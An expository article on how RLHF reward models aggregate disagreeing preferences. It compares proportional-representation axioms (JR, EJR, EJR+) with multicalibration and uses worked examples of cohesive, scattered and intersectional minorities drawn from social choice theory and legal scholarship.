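# Cohesive blocs and scattered minorities in reward modeling: proportional representation compared with multicalibration

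## How reward models combine the preferences of people who disagree

A reward model is a function, learned from human comparisons, that assigns a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train large language models to produce responses that score highly. The comparisons come from many people, who disagree about tone, politics, religion, acceptable risk and much else. A reward model is therefore a rule for combining their judgments, whether or not its developers think of it as one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) study it this way in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences become collective decisions.

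Researchers have proposed two kinds of guarantee for people whose preferences might otherwise be lost in the combined score. Proportional axioms, such as justified representation, ensure some representation for any group that is large enough and agrees on a response. Multicalibration requires predictions to be correct on average for every group on a long list of overlapping groups, whether or not the members agree. How much either guarantee helps these people depends on how the scores are produced and used.

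### From comparisons to scores

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

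The preferences are usually pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Some interfaces offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before fitting, which discards the strength of the preference. AI judges now supply some of the comparisons, though the leading laboratories do not publish what share. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out that voters in an election typically rank a fixed list of candidates, whereas each annotator sees a tiny part of an endless space of responses. They add that the annotators may not resemble the public and that the reward model has to score responses nobody has judged.

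To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

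Suppose 70 percent of people prefer response A, 30 percent prefer B, and the developers pool everyone's judgments. If *d* is the score difference r(A) − r(B), the average loss per judgment is −0.7 log σ(*d*) − 0.3 log(1 − σ(*d*)), and its derivative is σ(*d*) − 0.7. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(*d*) = 0.7, so A scores ln(7/3), or about 0.85, higher than B. The fitted model ranks A first and correctly predicts a 70 percent chance that a randomly chosen person will pick A.

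The score follows the pooled split because the loss depends only on that split, not on who made which choice. A population in which 70 percent always pick A and 30 percent always pick B produces the same data, and so the same scores, as one in which everybody picks A 70 percent of the time. The scores also don't reflect how strongly people feel. The survey by Halpern and colleagues notes that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population split evenly between strong opponents from one that does not care. Two comparisons per person can, under mild assumptions about the structure of preferences. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes single-number scores as still the standard interface in RLHF and counts the compression of differing preferences among their unavoidable drawbacks.

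When there are more than two responses and each can take any score, pooled fitting ranks them by Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 51 percent of people rank three responses A, C, B and 49 percent rank them C, B, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but C ranks first because its average win rate is 74.5 percent and A's is 51 percent. A response that nearly everyone finds acceptable thus tends to rank above one that a narrow majority favors. Some developers replace each split with its majority verdict before fitting, which discards the preferences of the 30 percent in our earlier example.

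Sometimes no set of scores can match people's judgments. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, where two thirds of judgments favor the first over the second, two thirds the second over the third, and two thirds the third over the first. Matching each comparison requires a score gap of ln 2. The gaps from first to second, second to third, and third back to first must add up to zero, but here they add up to 3 ln 2. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair instead of the actual two-thirds majority.

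### What optimization does to a 70/30 split

So far the minority is still visible, as the 0.3 that the reward model predicts. It can vanish in the next step. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt; a language model is one. In RLHF the developers look for the policy with the highest expected reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what the best policy looks like when a population splits over two responses. For the 70/30 case their result becomes

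$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 70 percent of the time at β = 1. But Slocum and colleagues put the values that developers use between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the ratio of A to B is (7/3)¹⁰, or roughly 4,800 to one, and A makes up 99.98 percent of responses. At 0.01, the model practically never produces B. The same formula turns even a 51/49 split into 60/40 at β = 0.1 and 98/2 at β = 0.01.

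Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this preference collapse. They stress that the bias persists even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so better preference data would not remove it. The formula describes an ideal optimum, which developers who stop training early will not reach. Still, Xiao and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which language models often put more than 99 percent probability on the dominant opinion, roughly as the formula predicts. Both teams propose changing the penalty so that it directly rewards variety. In tests on Llama-2-7B, the version by Xiao and colleagues reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57, which is still far from a match.

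Collapse is a fault, and guarantees for minorities matter, to the extent that the disagreement is real. If the 30 percent misread the question or clicked carelessly, a policy that ignores them filters out errors, much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues concede that raters disagree on 37 percent of comparisons in the dataset they train on, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or as signal among the field's open questions.

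### Four things a system can deliver

The guarantees attach to different outputs, and much confusion comes from comparing a promise about one output with a promise about another.

The simplest output is one response for everyone. In the 70/30 case, a system that always gives A satisfies 70 percent of people, and no single response does better if A and B are the only candidates.

A slate is a set of *k* responses chosen to represent a whole population; voting theorists call it a committee. A slate that contains both A and B shows everyone the response they prefer. Under the usual quota, a group is entitled to one place if it contains at least *n*/*k* of the *n* people. The 30 percent therefore fall short on a slate of two, where the quota is half the population, but qualify on a slate of four, where it is a quarter. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy,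 Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a system that simulates individual people, picks perhaps ten of a thousand simulations for a given prompt, and merges their responses into one answer. The paper's guarantee covers the ten responses but leaves the question of how to merge them fairly to future work, so a group can have a place on the slate and still have little influence on the final answer.

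A system may instead use a weighted mixture of reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with several, whose weights sum to one, and trains a separate policy on each. In the 70/30 case, reward functions that rank A first would carry a total weight of 0.7 and those that rank B first 0.3. This match between weights and shares of people is called pairwise calibration. The system can then show the policies' responses side by side, distill them into a consensus statement, pick the policy that best fits a preference the user has declared, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. Random drawing reproduces the 70/30 split across many requests but ignores who is asking. A person who prefers A gets A 70 percent of the time, and a person who prefers B gets B 30 percent of the time. Overall,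 58 percent of requests (0.7² + 0.3²) get the preferred response, compared with 70 percent if the system always gave A.

Last, the policy can vary with what the system knows about the user. If a stated preference or a recorded trait reveals which group someone belongs to, the system can give everyone the response they want. Otherwise, it has to guess A again. Halpern and colleagues (2025) warn that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Personalization tries to solve this problem by estimating each user's reward from a few of that user's choices. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues point out that this risks narrowing what people read and confirming what they already think.

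Work on these alternatives is called pluralistic alignment, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines as aligning language models to serve diverse preferences simultaneously. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, sort the literature by three objectives. Overton pluralism means covering the range of views that people hold, a task suited to a slate. Distributional pluralism means reproducing how common each view is, as a sampled mixture does. Steerable pluralism means following a specified perspective or group, which suits policies that vary by user. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization to a single individual as a neighboring problem.

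Wu and Bodhwani also ask whose preferences define success, which could be those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. The names of the objectives don't specify this. Of the 29 papers that met their criteria, four pursue Overton pluralism, all with the whole population as the reference. None of the four checks whether the views within a particular subgroup are covered, which is where one would look for a neglected minority.

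### Axioms, calibration and sample complexity

In voting theory, an axiom is a property that a rule must have on every possible set of ballots. Dai and Fleisig explain that when there is no correct answer to test a result against, one can still ask whether the procedure respects certain principles. Unanimity, for example, requires a rule to rank A above B if every voter prefers A to B. A rule that fails on even one set of ballots violates the axiom, however well it does on average. Pooled Bradley-Terry fitting satisfies unanimity when each response has its own free score. When the score is a linear function of a response's features, it can fail. According to a theorem in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, the fitted reward can then rank one response above another that everybody prefers. Justified representation is also an axiom, but it constrains slates and applies when the members of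 a large enough group agree.

A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that those it gives a 70 percent probability happen 70 percent of the time. For a reward model, this applies to the probability computed from a score difference, because the raw score, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cautions, has no probabilistic meaning. Calibration concerns averages, which can hide errors about particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50/50 split exactly right but is badly wrong about both groups. Multicalibration addresses this by requiring predictions to be right on average within every listed group, at every predicted value.

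Sample complexity is the number of sampled people or judgments needed to meet a guarantee with high probability. Estimating a 70/30 split to within three percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes about 900 randomly chosen people, and halving the error takes four times as many. The size of the population hardly matters once it is large. Kraiczy and colleagues prove something similar for slates: the sample they need grows only with the logarithm of the population, under an assumption about the form of people's reward functions. The size of a group matters much more. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population, estimating the split within it to the same precision by random sampling alone takes about 18,000 people, because only about 900 of them will be members. Groups defined by several traits are smaller still, and Wu and Bodhwani caution that an estimate by age, gender and religion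 together may rest on far fewer respondents than an estimate by gender.

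## What separates a bloc from a scattered or intersectional minority

Two minorities of the same size can need different kinds of protection. If 30 people in a hundred want the same response, they can ask for it together, but if they want different things, they have no common request. If no recorded trait identifies them, developers may not even know that they form a group. American legal scholars wrote about both problems in the 1980s, and the word "intersectional" comes from that work.

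### Ackerman on anonymous and diffuse groups

In 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court suggested, in a footnote to *Carolene Products*, that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might justify closer judicial review of laws that affect them. It reasoned that ordinary politics fails such groups. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman disagreed in *Beyond Carolene Products* (1985). He argued that once everyone can vote, being discrete and insular usually helps a group politically, and that the minorities with the strongest complaint are often "anonymous and diffuse".

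A group is discrete if outsiders can easily identify its members, and anonymous if they can't. On a separate scale, it is insular if its members deal with one another often and in many settings, and diffuse if they don't. Ackerman gives an example of each combination: Black Americans are discrete and insular, women are discrete and diffuse, gay people are anonymous and somewhat insular, and the poor are relatively anonymous and diffuse.

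To show why insularity helps, Ackerman compares two groups that each make up 12 percent of the population, one socially isolated and the other spread evenly through society. Both face the free-rider problem, because a member benefits from a lobby whether or not that member contributes to it. In the insular group, people contribute partly to express who they are, and their neighbors notice if they don't. Organizers can spread the word through existing churches, businesses and unions, and choose leaders members already trust. If the members also live near one another, they may decide elections in 20 or 30 congressional districts. Anonymous groups face a further obstacle, because people who can escape prejudice by keeping quiet have to expose themselves to it before they can campaign openly.

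Ackerman limits the claim in two ways. First, intense prejudice can cancel all these advantages. A bloc of 25 minority legislators achieves little if the others would rather lose a bill than bargain with them. Second, a group that makes up only 0.01 percent of the population can expect little from democratic bargaining, even if nothing handicaps it.

Only part of this argument applies to reward models. Annotators don't have to form a lobby before someone asks for their judgment, so the burden of organizing mostly disappears. They still need a common demand, at least on a slate, because each place goes to one response and people can claim a place together only if they approve the same response. Social contact may encourage such agreement but doesn't ensure it. Members of a close-knit congregation can disagree on every prompt, and strangers across the country can all want shorter answers. The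 test for a bloc therefore has to be agreement rather than insularity. Discreteness applies more directly, since developers can identify a group's members only through recorded traits.

### Crenshaw and the combination of traits

Ackerman lists Black people and women as separate examples of groups. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, asked what happens to people who belong to both. Her first case was a suit by five Black women against General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis plant that began with the most recently hired workers.

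According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the company had employed one Black woman in St. Louis before 1970, as a janitor. In late 1973 it employed 155 Black women among about 8,500 workers, although Black women made up nearly 22 percent of the area's population. The layoffs of January 1974 reached workers hired as far back as May 1968, and every Black woman except the janitor lost her job.

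In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*, the trial judge, Wangelin (1976), ruled that the women could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". Crenshaw traces how this defeated them. General Motors had employed women, all of them white, for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the court saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate. The court wanted to merge the race claim with another suit against the company, which would have removed the part specific to Black women. It also worried about creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Groups multiply in the same way when someone lists them for a reward model, since ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 complete profiles.

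The ruling is a weak precedent. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit did not "subscribe entirely" to its reasoning, upheld part of the result on other grounds and reversed the rest. Crenshaw acknowledges that other courts protected Black women as a distinct group, but shows that the difficulty also took other forms. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the courts refused to let a Black woman represent all female employees because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She then had to rely on statistics about Black women alone, and there were too few Black women to prove a pattern. In *Payne v. Travenol*, Black women proved racial discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant, but the court withheld the remedy from Black men.

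Crenshaw concludes that Black women may suffer the same discrimination as white women, the same as Black men, both combined, or a kind directed at Black women in particular. In reward modeling, an intersectional minority corresponds only to the last of these, because its members' preferences are associated with a combination of traits and not with any one of the traits alone. The term also doesn't imply discrimination, which is Crenshaw's subject, since a group can have unusual preferences without suffering any.

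### Two questions about any minority

A minority is a cohesive group, or bloc, if its members all approve at least one common response and there are enough of them to meet the quota. Whether the recorded traits reveal who belongs to the minority is an independent question, and the answer depends on the records as much as on the people. For example, developers who record only age can't identify a group made up of young people in the countryside.

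| | Recorded traits reveal who belongs | Recorded traits do not reveal who belongs |
|---|---|---|
| **Members agree on a response and meet the quota** | Speakers of a regional language who all want replies in it, where developers record language | People of every age and region who all want answers without jokes |
| **Members do not agree, or are too few** | Young rural people who each want different career advice, where developers record age and residence | People with undisclosed debts who each want different financial advice |

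A minority is scattered if the majority's responses serve its members poorly and there is no single response they all approve of. Because "scattered" concerns agreement among members, while "intersectional" describes the link between preferences and traits, a minority can be scattered, intersectional, both or neither.

An invented population of 100 people shows the difference. They judge responses to one prompt, and five responses will be chosen for a slate, so the quota is 20 people. Group M has 45 members, who all approve the four responses a1 to a4. Group B has 25 members, who approve only b. Group D has 30 members in six clusters of five, and each cluster approves only its own response, from d1 for the first cluster to d6 for the sixth.

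Counting each candidate's supporters is enough to find the blocs. As Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues note in *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026), a cohesive group can form only around a candidate that its members share. Each of a1 to a4 has 45 supporters, b has 25, and each of d1 to d6 has five. M and B are blocs, but D is not, even though it has more members than B.

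Suppose also that the developers record age and residence, and that D contains exactly the people who are both young and rural. Another 20 people are young and urban, 20 are older and rural, and 30 are older and urban. M and B are spread almost evenly over these other three groups, with 13 members of M among the young urban people and 13 among the older rural people. Then 26 percent of the 50 young people approve a1, as do 26 percent of the 50 rural people, compared with 45 percent of people overall. Nobody who is both young and rural approves it, but the developers can see this only by considering the two traits together.

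D is therefore both intersectional and scattered. Its members' combination of traits predicts that they won't approve a1 to a4 or b, but not which response they would approve instead.

In a variant of this population, all 30 members of D approve a single response, d. Their traits have not changed, so D is still intersectional, but it is now a bloc, and a larger one than B. A group can also be scattered without being intersectional. If the original six clusters consisted of everyone over 75, one trait would be enough to identify them.

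### Groups that agree only on what they reject

The members of the original D have in common the responses they don't approve, but the definition of a cohesive group doesn't take these into account. Approval ballots also can't show how strongly people object to a response, because people leave responses unmarked out of indifference as well as hostility.

Voting theory has a separate idea for shared rejection, the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition can block an option if all its members prefer a large enough set of alternatives to it, and a larger coalition needs fewer alternatives. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) adapts the idea to disapproval. In this version, a coalition of *s* people out of *n* blocks an option if none of them approves it and they all prefer a share of the options greater than 1 − *s*/*n* to it.

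D's threshold is 70 percent, and there are eleven responses. Suppose its members all rank a1, a2, a3 and a4 last, in that order, below b and all the d responses. They then all prefer ten of the eleven responses to a4, nine to a3, eight to a2 and seven to a1. Eight elevenths is 73 percent and seven elevenths is 64 percent, so D can block a2, a3 and a4 but not a1. If its members ranked those four in conflicting orders, so that none was unanimously preferred to another, they would agree on only seven responses better than each and could block none. D's members therefore need some agreement about which responses are worst even to use a veto, and a veto doesn't give them any response they approve.

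The count also depends on which alternatives are listed, which is awkward when a language model can produce endless responses. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) handles this by drawing alternatives at random from a distribution and measuring shares of that distribution.

It is also unclear whether a successful veto should use up part of a group's entitlement. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (2025) raises the possibility that people who gain by keeping disliked candidates out should have that influence counted against their entitlement. D would then have a weaker claim to a place of its own after blocking three responses.

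Full rankings can reveal agreement that approvals don't show. Theorists call a group a solid coalition if its members all rank the same set of candidates above everything else, in any order. If all of D ranks d1 to d6 first, it is solid, although no two clusters share a favorite. If some members place b among the six, it is almost solid. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) proves that guaranteeing representation to almost-solid coalitions is equivalent to a form of veto protection when the voters' rankings and the final ranking are both reversed. The number of distinct outside candidates that disrupt the agreement limits how much the coalition loses. A developer who collects only approvals can't tell whether D is almost solid or consists of six groups with no positive preferences in common.

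### Groups just under the quota

Suppose six members of B approve a1 instead. The other 19 still agree on b, so they aren't scattered, but they are one short of the quota, so they aren't a bloc either. *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting* (Becker and Frank, 2025) gives an example with ten voters, two places and a quota of five. A committee can satisfy justified representation while ignoring two groups of four, even though another available committee would represent the voters more evenly.

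Whether a group counts as a bloc also depends on the quota. *Justified Representation* (2025) gives versions of the axioms for the smaller Droop quota, *n*/(*k* + 1), under which 17 people are enough for a place on our slate of five. The 19 supporters of b would then qualify, but the clusters in D would still be too small, because a group of five needs a slate with 20 places at the usual quota.

Becker and Frank propose lowering the quota as far as each set of ballots allows. For justified representation, this means choosing the slate that minimizes the size of the largest group whose members all approve a common response but have no approved response on the slate. In their experiments, the achievable quota is usually far below Droop's. This helps a near-bloc such as the 19 but does much less for D. In the original population, a slate of a1 to a4 and b leaves out all six clusters (30 people),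 while a slate of a1, b, d1, d2 and d3 leaves out three (15 people). The two slates score the same because the largest neglected group with a shared approved response has five members in both cases.

### People who belong to several minorities

A slate of *k* places can accommodate every group that meets the quota if the groups don't overlap, because there can be at most *k* of them. Overlapping groups can outnumber the places. Chingoma and colleagues discuss an election with 12 voters and three places, which makes the quota four, where four candidates each have enough supporters to form a cohesive group. Four separate groups would need 16 voters, so some voters must belong to more than one group, and three places are too few to elect all four candidates. A weaker requirement is that every member of every cohesive group approves of at least one elected candidate. This can also be impossible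 to meet, though it was often achievable in the team's experiments.

A group can also become weaker when some of its members belong to a second group. In the variant where all 30 members of D approve d, suppose that 11 of them also approve b, and that the slate includes b but not d. Those 11 have a response they approve, but the other 19 have none and are one person short of a quota. If only ten had approved b, the other 20 would have met the quota exactly.

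## What justified representation promises to groups that agree

Justified representation (JR) guarantees that if a group meets the quota and its members all approve a common response, at least one of them approves a selected response. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) proposed the axiom in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, for elections in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. They reason that when *n* voters fill *k* places, each group of *n*/*k* voters "deserves" a representative.

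Choosing the most-approved candidates doesn't achieve this. If 51 percent of voters approve one set of *k* candidates and 49 percent approve another, the first set fills every place. Something similar can happen in the invented population of 100 people. M has 45 members who approve a1 to a4, B has 25 who approve b, and D has 30 in six clusters that each approve a different response. In the variant where all of D approves d, the five most-approved responses are a1 to a4 and d, so B gets nothing even though its 25 members exceed the quota of 20.

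Giving less weight to people who already have a response they approve of on the slate helps, but it doesn't always guarantee JR. Reweighted approval voting picks one candidate at a time and counts a supporter who already has one approved candidate as half a vote, one who has two as a third, and so on. *Proportional Justified Representation* (Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind et al., 2016) proves that this rule satisfies JR for up to five places but can fail for six or more. Its counterexample has 5,992 voters and six places, so the quota is just under 999. One candidate has 1,000 supporters who approve of nobody else, so JR requires that candidate to be elected, but the candidate loses in every round.

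### Definitions

Person *i*'s approval ballot, $A_i$, is the set of responses that person approves. If *W* is the slate, then $|A_i \cap W|$ is the number of responses on it that person *i* approves. For a whole number ℓ, a group *S* is ℓ-cohesive if it is large enough for ℓ places and its members all approve at least ℓ common responses:

$$|S| \ge \ell\,\frac{n}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big|\bigcap_{i\in S} A_i\Big| \ge \ell.$$

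With 100 people and five places, a 2-cohesive group needs 40 people who share two responses. M is therefore 2-cohesive and B is 1-cohesive, while D contains no cohesive group at all. The main axioms are as follows:

- JR: every 1-cohesive group has at least one member with $|A_i \cap W| \ge 1$.
- Proportional justified representation (PJR): for every ℓ and every ℓ-cohesive group, $|W \cap \bigcup_{i\in S} A_i| \ge \ell$. The slate contains at least ℓ responses that somebody in the group approves.
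- Extended justified representation (EJR): for every ℓ, every ℓ-cohesive group has at least one member with $|A_i \cap W| \ge \ell$.
- EJR+: there is no omitted response *c*, whole number ℓ and group of at least ℓ*n*/*k* people such that everyone in the group approves *c* and has $|A_i \cap W| < \ell$.

JR guarantees no more to a large group than to a small one. The slate a1, b, d1, d2, d3 satisfies JR, but M gets only one place when it has enough members for two, so the slate fails both PJR and EJR.

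PJR counts the elected candidates approved by anyone in a cohesive group, while EJR requires at least one voter in the group to approve enough of them individually. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues show the difference with eight voters and four places. Voters 1 to 4 each approve only one candidate, c1 to c4 respectively. Voters 5 to 8 each approve a different one of those four candidates, plus c5 and c6. The committee c1 to c4 gives every voter exactly one approved candidate and satisfies PJR. It fails EJR because voters 5 to 8 are 2-cohesive and none of them has two approved candidates on the committee. But it is the only committee that includes an approved candidate for every voter, since voters 1 to 4 approve nobody else. In this election, EJR therefore requires leaving at least one voter with no approved candidate so that one of voters 5 to 8 can have two.

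Under EJR+, which Brill and Peters (2023) introduced in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*, a group can claim several places even if its members agree on only one response, provided the slate omits that response. Suppose 45 of our 100 people approve x, 23 of them also approve y, and the other 22 also approve z. If the slate includes y and z but not x, each of the 45 has one approved response on it. EJR allows this, because they have only x in common and so aren't 2-cohesive. EJR+ doesn't, because x has more than 40 supporters and each of them has fewer than two approved responses on the slate.

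The axioms form a chain:

$$\text{EJR+} \Rightarrow \text{EJR} \Rightarrow \text{PJR} \Rightarrow \text{JR}.$$

EJR+ implies EJR. If a slate violates EJR, there is an ℓ-cohesive group in which no member approves ℓ responses on the slate. The members all approve at least ℓ responses in common, so the slate must leave out at least one of these, which violates EJR+. EJR implies PJR because if one member approves ℓ responses on the slate, the group as a whole has at least ℓ approved responses there. PJR with ℓ = 1 is JR. PJR+ relaxes PJR's cohesion requirement in the same way that EJR+ relaxes EJR's. It follows from EJR+ and implies PJR, but is neither stronger nor weaker than EJR. According to *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026), no axiom in this family that is known to be satisfiable for every set of ballots is stronger than EJR+.

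### Protection without a list of groups

These axioms apply to every subset of the population. A hundred people form about 10³⁰ subsets, and EJR+ covers each one that is large enough and whose members agree on an omitted response. Developers don't have to record people's age, religion or taste in jokes, or decide in advance whether any of these matters. The relevant groups can also change from one prompt to the next. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) points out that a discussion of New York's city budget divides people differently from a discussion of a basketball game, and that JR adapts to both divisions.

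The guarantee applies only to groups whose members agree. The slate a1, a2, a3, a4, b satisfies EJR+ in the original population even though it includes no response that any of D's 30 members support. None of D's responses has more than five supporters, so no omitted response has enough support for its omission to violate the axiom. D consists of exactly the people who are both young and rural, but these shared traits don't help them because neither the ballots nor the axioms refer to them.

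### The greedy justified candidate rule

Brill and Peters turn the definition of EJR+ into a procedure that starts with an empty slate and ℓ = *k*. Each step adds one unselected response that has at least ℓ*n*/*k* supporters who each approve fewer than ℓ responses already on the slate. When no such response remains, the procedure lowers ℓ by one. It stops after ℓ = 1.

| ℓ | Supporters needed | Added in the original population | Added if all of D approves d |
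|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | none | none |
| 4 | 80 | none | none |
| 3 | 60 | none | none |
| 2 | 40 | a1, a2 | a1, a2 |
| 1 | 20 | b | b, d |

No response has 60 supporters, so the rule selects nothing in the first three rounds. At ℓ = 2, each of a1 to a4 has 45 supporters with no approved response on the slate. Suppose the rule takes a1. The 45 supporters now have one approved response each, still fewer than two, so the rule also takes a2. They then have two each, so a3 and a4 no longer qualify. At ℓ = 1, b has 25 supporters with no approved response on the slate, so the rule takes b. Each of d1 to d6 has only five supporters, so the rule stops with two places unfilled. The developers can fill these as they like without violating EJR+.

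If all of D approves d, then d has 30 supporters and joins the slate at ℓ = 1. At this step, the rule counts only the people who approve d and don't yet have a response they approve on the slate. It uses no information about who belongs to D or what they have in common.

The result satisfies EJR+ because the rule finishes each round ℓ only when no omitted response has at least ℓ*n*/*k* supporters who each approve fewer than ℓ responses on the slate. Later rounds only add responses, so no omitted response can have that many such supporters on the final slate either.

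The rule also never needs more than *k* places. To show this, Brill and Peters imagine giving each person a budget of *k*/*n*, for a total of *k*, and charging 1 for each response, split equally among the supporters who qualified it. In round ℓ there are at least ℓ*n*/*k* of these supporters, so each pays at most *k*/(ℓ*n*), and payments in earlier rounds were smaller. Each has paid at most ℓ − 1 times before, because they have fewer than ℓ approved responses on the slate. Each therefore pays at most ℓ × *k*/(ℓ*n*) = *k*/*n* in total, so nobody overspends and the rule selects at most *k* responses.

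In the original population, everyone starts with 0.05. Each member of M pays 1/45 twice, about 0.044 in all, and each member of B pays 0.04, which leaves each group with 0.25 in total. D still has its entire 1.5. That is enough to pay for one response, but each response has only five supporters in D and so can collect at most 0.25 there. The unspent money adds up to 2, which equals the number of unfilled places.

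The order of selection can matter when groups overlap, as in the earlier case where 11 of the 30 people who approve d also approve b. If the rule adds d first, the 25 members of B still have nothing, so it adds b as well. If it adds b first, only 19 supporters of d still have nothing, so d no longer qualifies. Both results satisfy EJR+, but the second leaves those 19 people with nothing while two places are free.

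### How many members benefit

Those 19 people have no claim because 11 others who approve d happened to approve b too. When a group only just meets the quota, one satisfied member is enough to remove its claim. Tao, Zhang and Zhou give an example with four voters and one place in *The Degree of (Extended) Justified Representation and Its Optimization*. All four voters approve the first candidate, three approve the second, two approve the third and one approves the fourth. Electing any of these candidates, even the fourth, satisfies JR, EJR and EJR+.

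The promise is stronger for groups well above the quota, because the axioms still apply to the members who remain after the satisfied ones are set aside. Lackner and Skowron (2022), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, use this argument to answer the complaint that EJR protects only one person. If 25 people approve the same response, JR ensures that at least one of them approves something on the slate. The other 24 still meet the quota of 20, so at least one of them must too, and the argument repeats until only 19 are left. At least six of the 25 are therefore served. In a group of 60, at least 41 are. The number who can go unserved is always just below one quota, which may be almost all of a small bloc.

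Guaranteeing representation to every member of a cohesive group would be better, but this can be impossible when groups overlap. Lackner and Skowron give an example with 12 voters and three places, where representing every member of four cohesive groups would take four places.

One guarantee between these extremes concerns the average number of responses on the slate that members of an ℓ-cohesive group approve. *Proportionality Degree of Multiwinner Rules* (2018) calls the average that a rule can guarantee the rule's proportionality degree. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues prove that EJR ensures an average of at least (ℓ − 1)/2 when *k* divides *n*. Their proof uses the same process of setting members aside. Suppose 45 people all approve the same two responses. While at least 40 remain, one of them approves at least two responses on the slate, so the first six people set aside have at least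 two each. While at least 20 remain, one of them approves at least one, so the next 20 have at least one each. The last 19 may have none. The average is therefore at least 32/45, or 0.71, which is above the general bound of 0.5.

PJR is much weaker on this measure. In another example from the same paper, *n* voters fill *n* places, and each approves *n* shared candidates plus one personal favorite. Electing the favorites satisfies PJR but gives each voter only one approved candidate, while electing the shared candidates would give each voter *n*.

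Brill and Peters show that EJR+ extends the (ℓ − 1)/2 bound on the average to any group of at least ℓ*n*/*k* people who agree on an omitted response. Proportional approval voting guarantees every ℓ-cohesive group a higher average, above ℓ − 1. It chooses the slate with the highest total score, where a person with *j* approved responses in the slate contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*j*. Lackner and Skowron report a proof that no rule can guarantee ℓ − 1 plus any fixed amount. *Optimal Average Satisfaction and Extended Justified Representation in Polynomial Time* (2017) proves that a slate satisfies EJR if every ℓ-cohesive group has an average above ℓ − 1, because somebody in each group must then have at least ℓ approved responses.

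For a minority whose size is exactly one quota, these averages guarantee almost nothing, because ℓ − 1 is zero. Tao and colleagues instead count how many members of each cohesive group are represented. A slate has a JR degree of *c* if at least *c* members of every cohesive group have an approved response on it. Ordinary JR guarantees a degree of one, and the highest possible degree is *n*/*k*, rounded up. They start with greedy approval voting, which repeatedly adds the most-approved response and removes its supporters from the count, and prove that it guarantees a degree of at least *n*/*k*². With 100 people and five places, that is at least four people in every cohesive group of 20.

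In the original population, greedy approval voting does far better than this. It picks a1, then b, then three of D's responses, which serves everyone in M and B. In general, though, finding the slate with the highest degree is NP-hard, so no known fast method works for all ballots. Getting much closer to the highest degree than greedy approval voting does is also NP-hard in the worst case.

Giving more voters a representative can also conflict with raising the average number of approved candidates per voter. Tao and colleagues describe an example with nine voters and three seats. One committee gives six voters three approved candidates each and the other three voters none. Another gives the six two each and the other three one each. The first committee has the higher average in its cohesive groups, but the second is plainly better for a minority on the edge of a bloc because it leaves nobody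 out.

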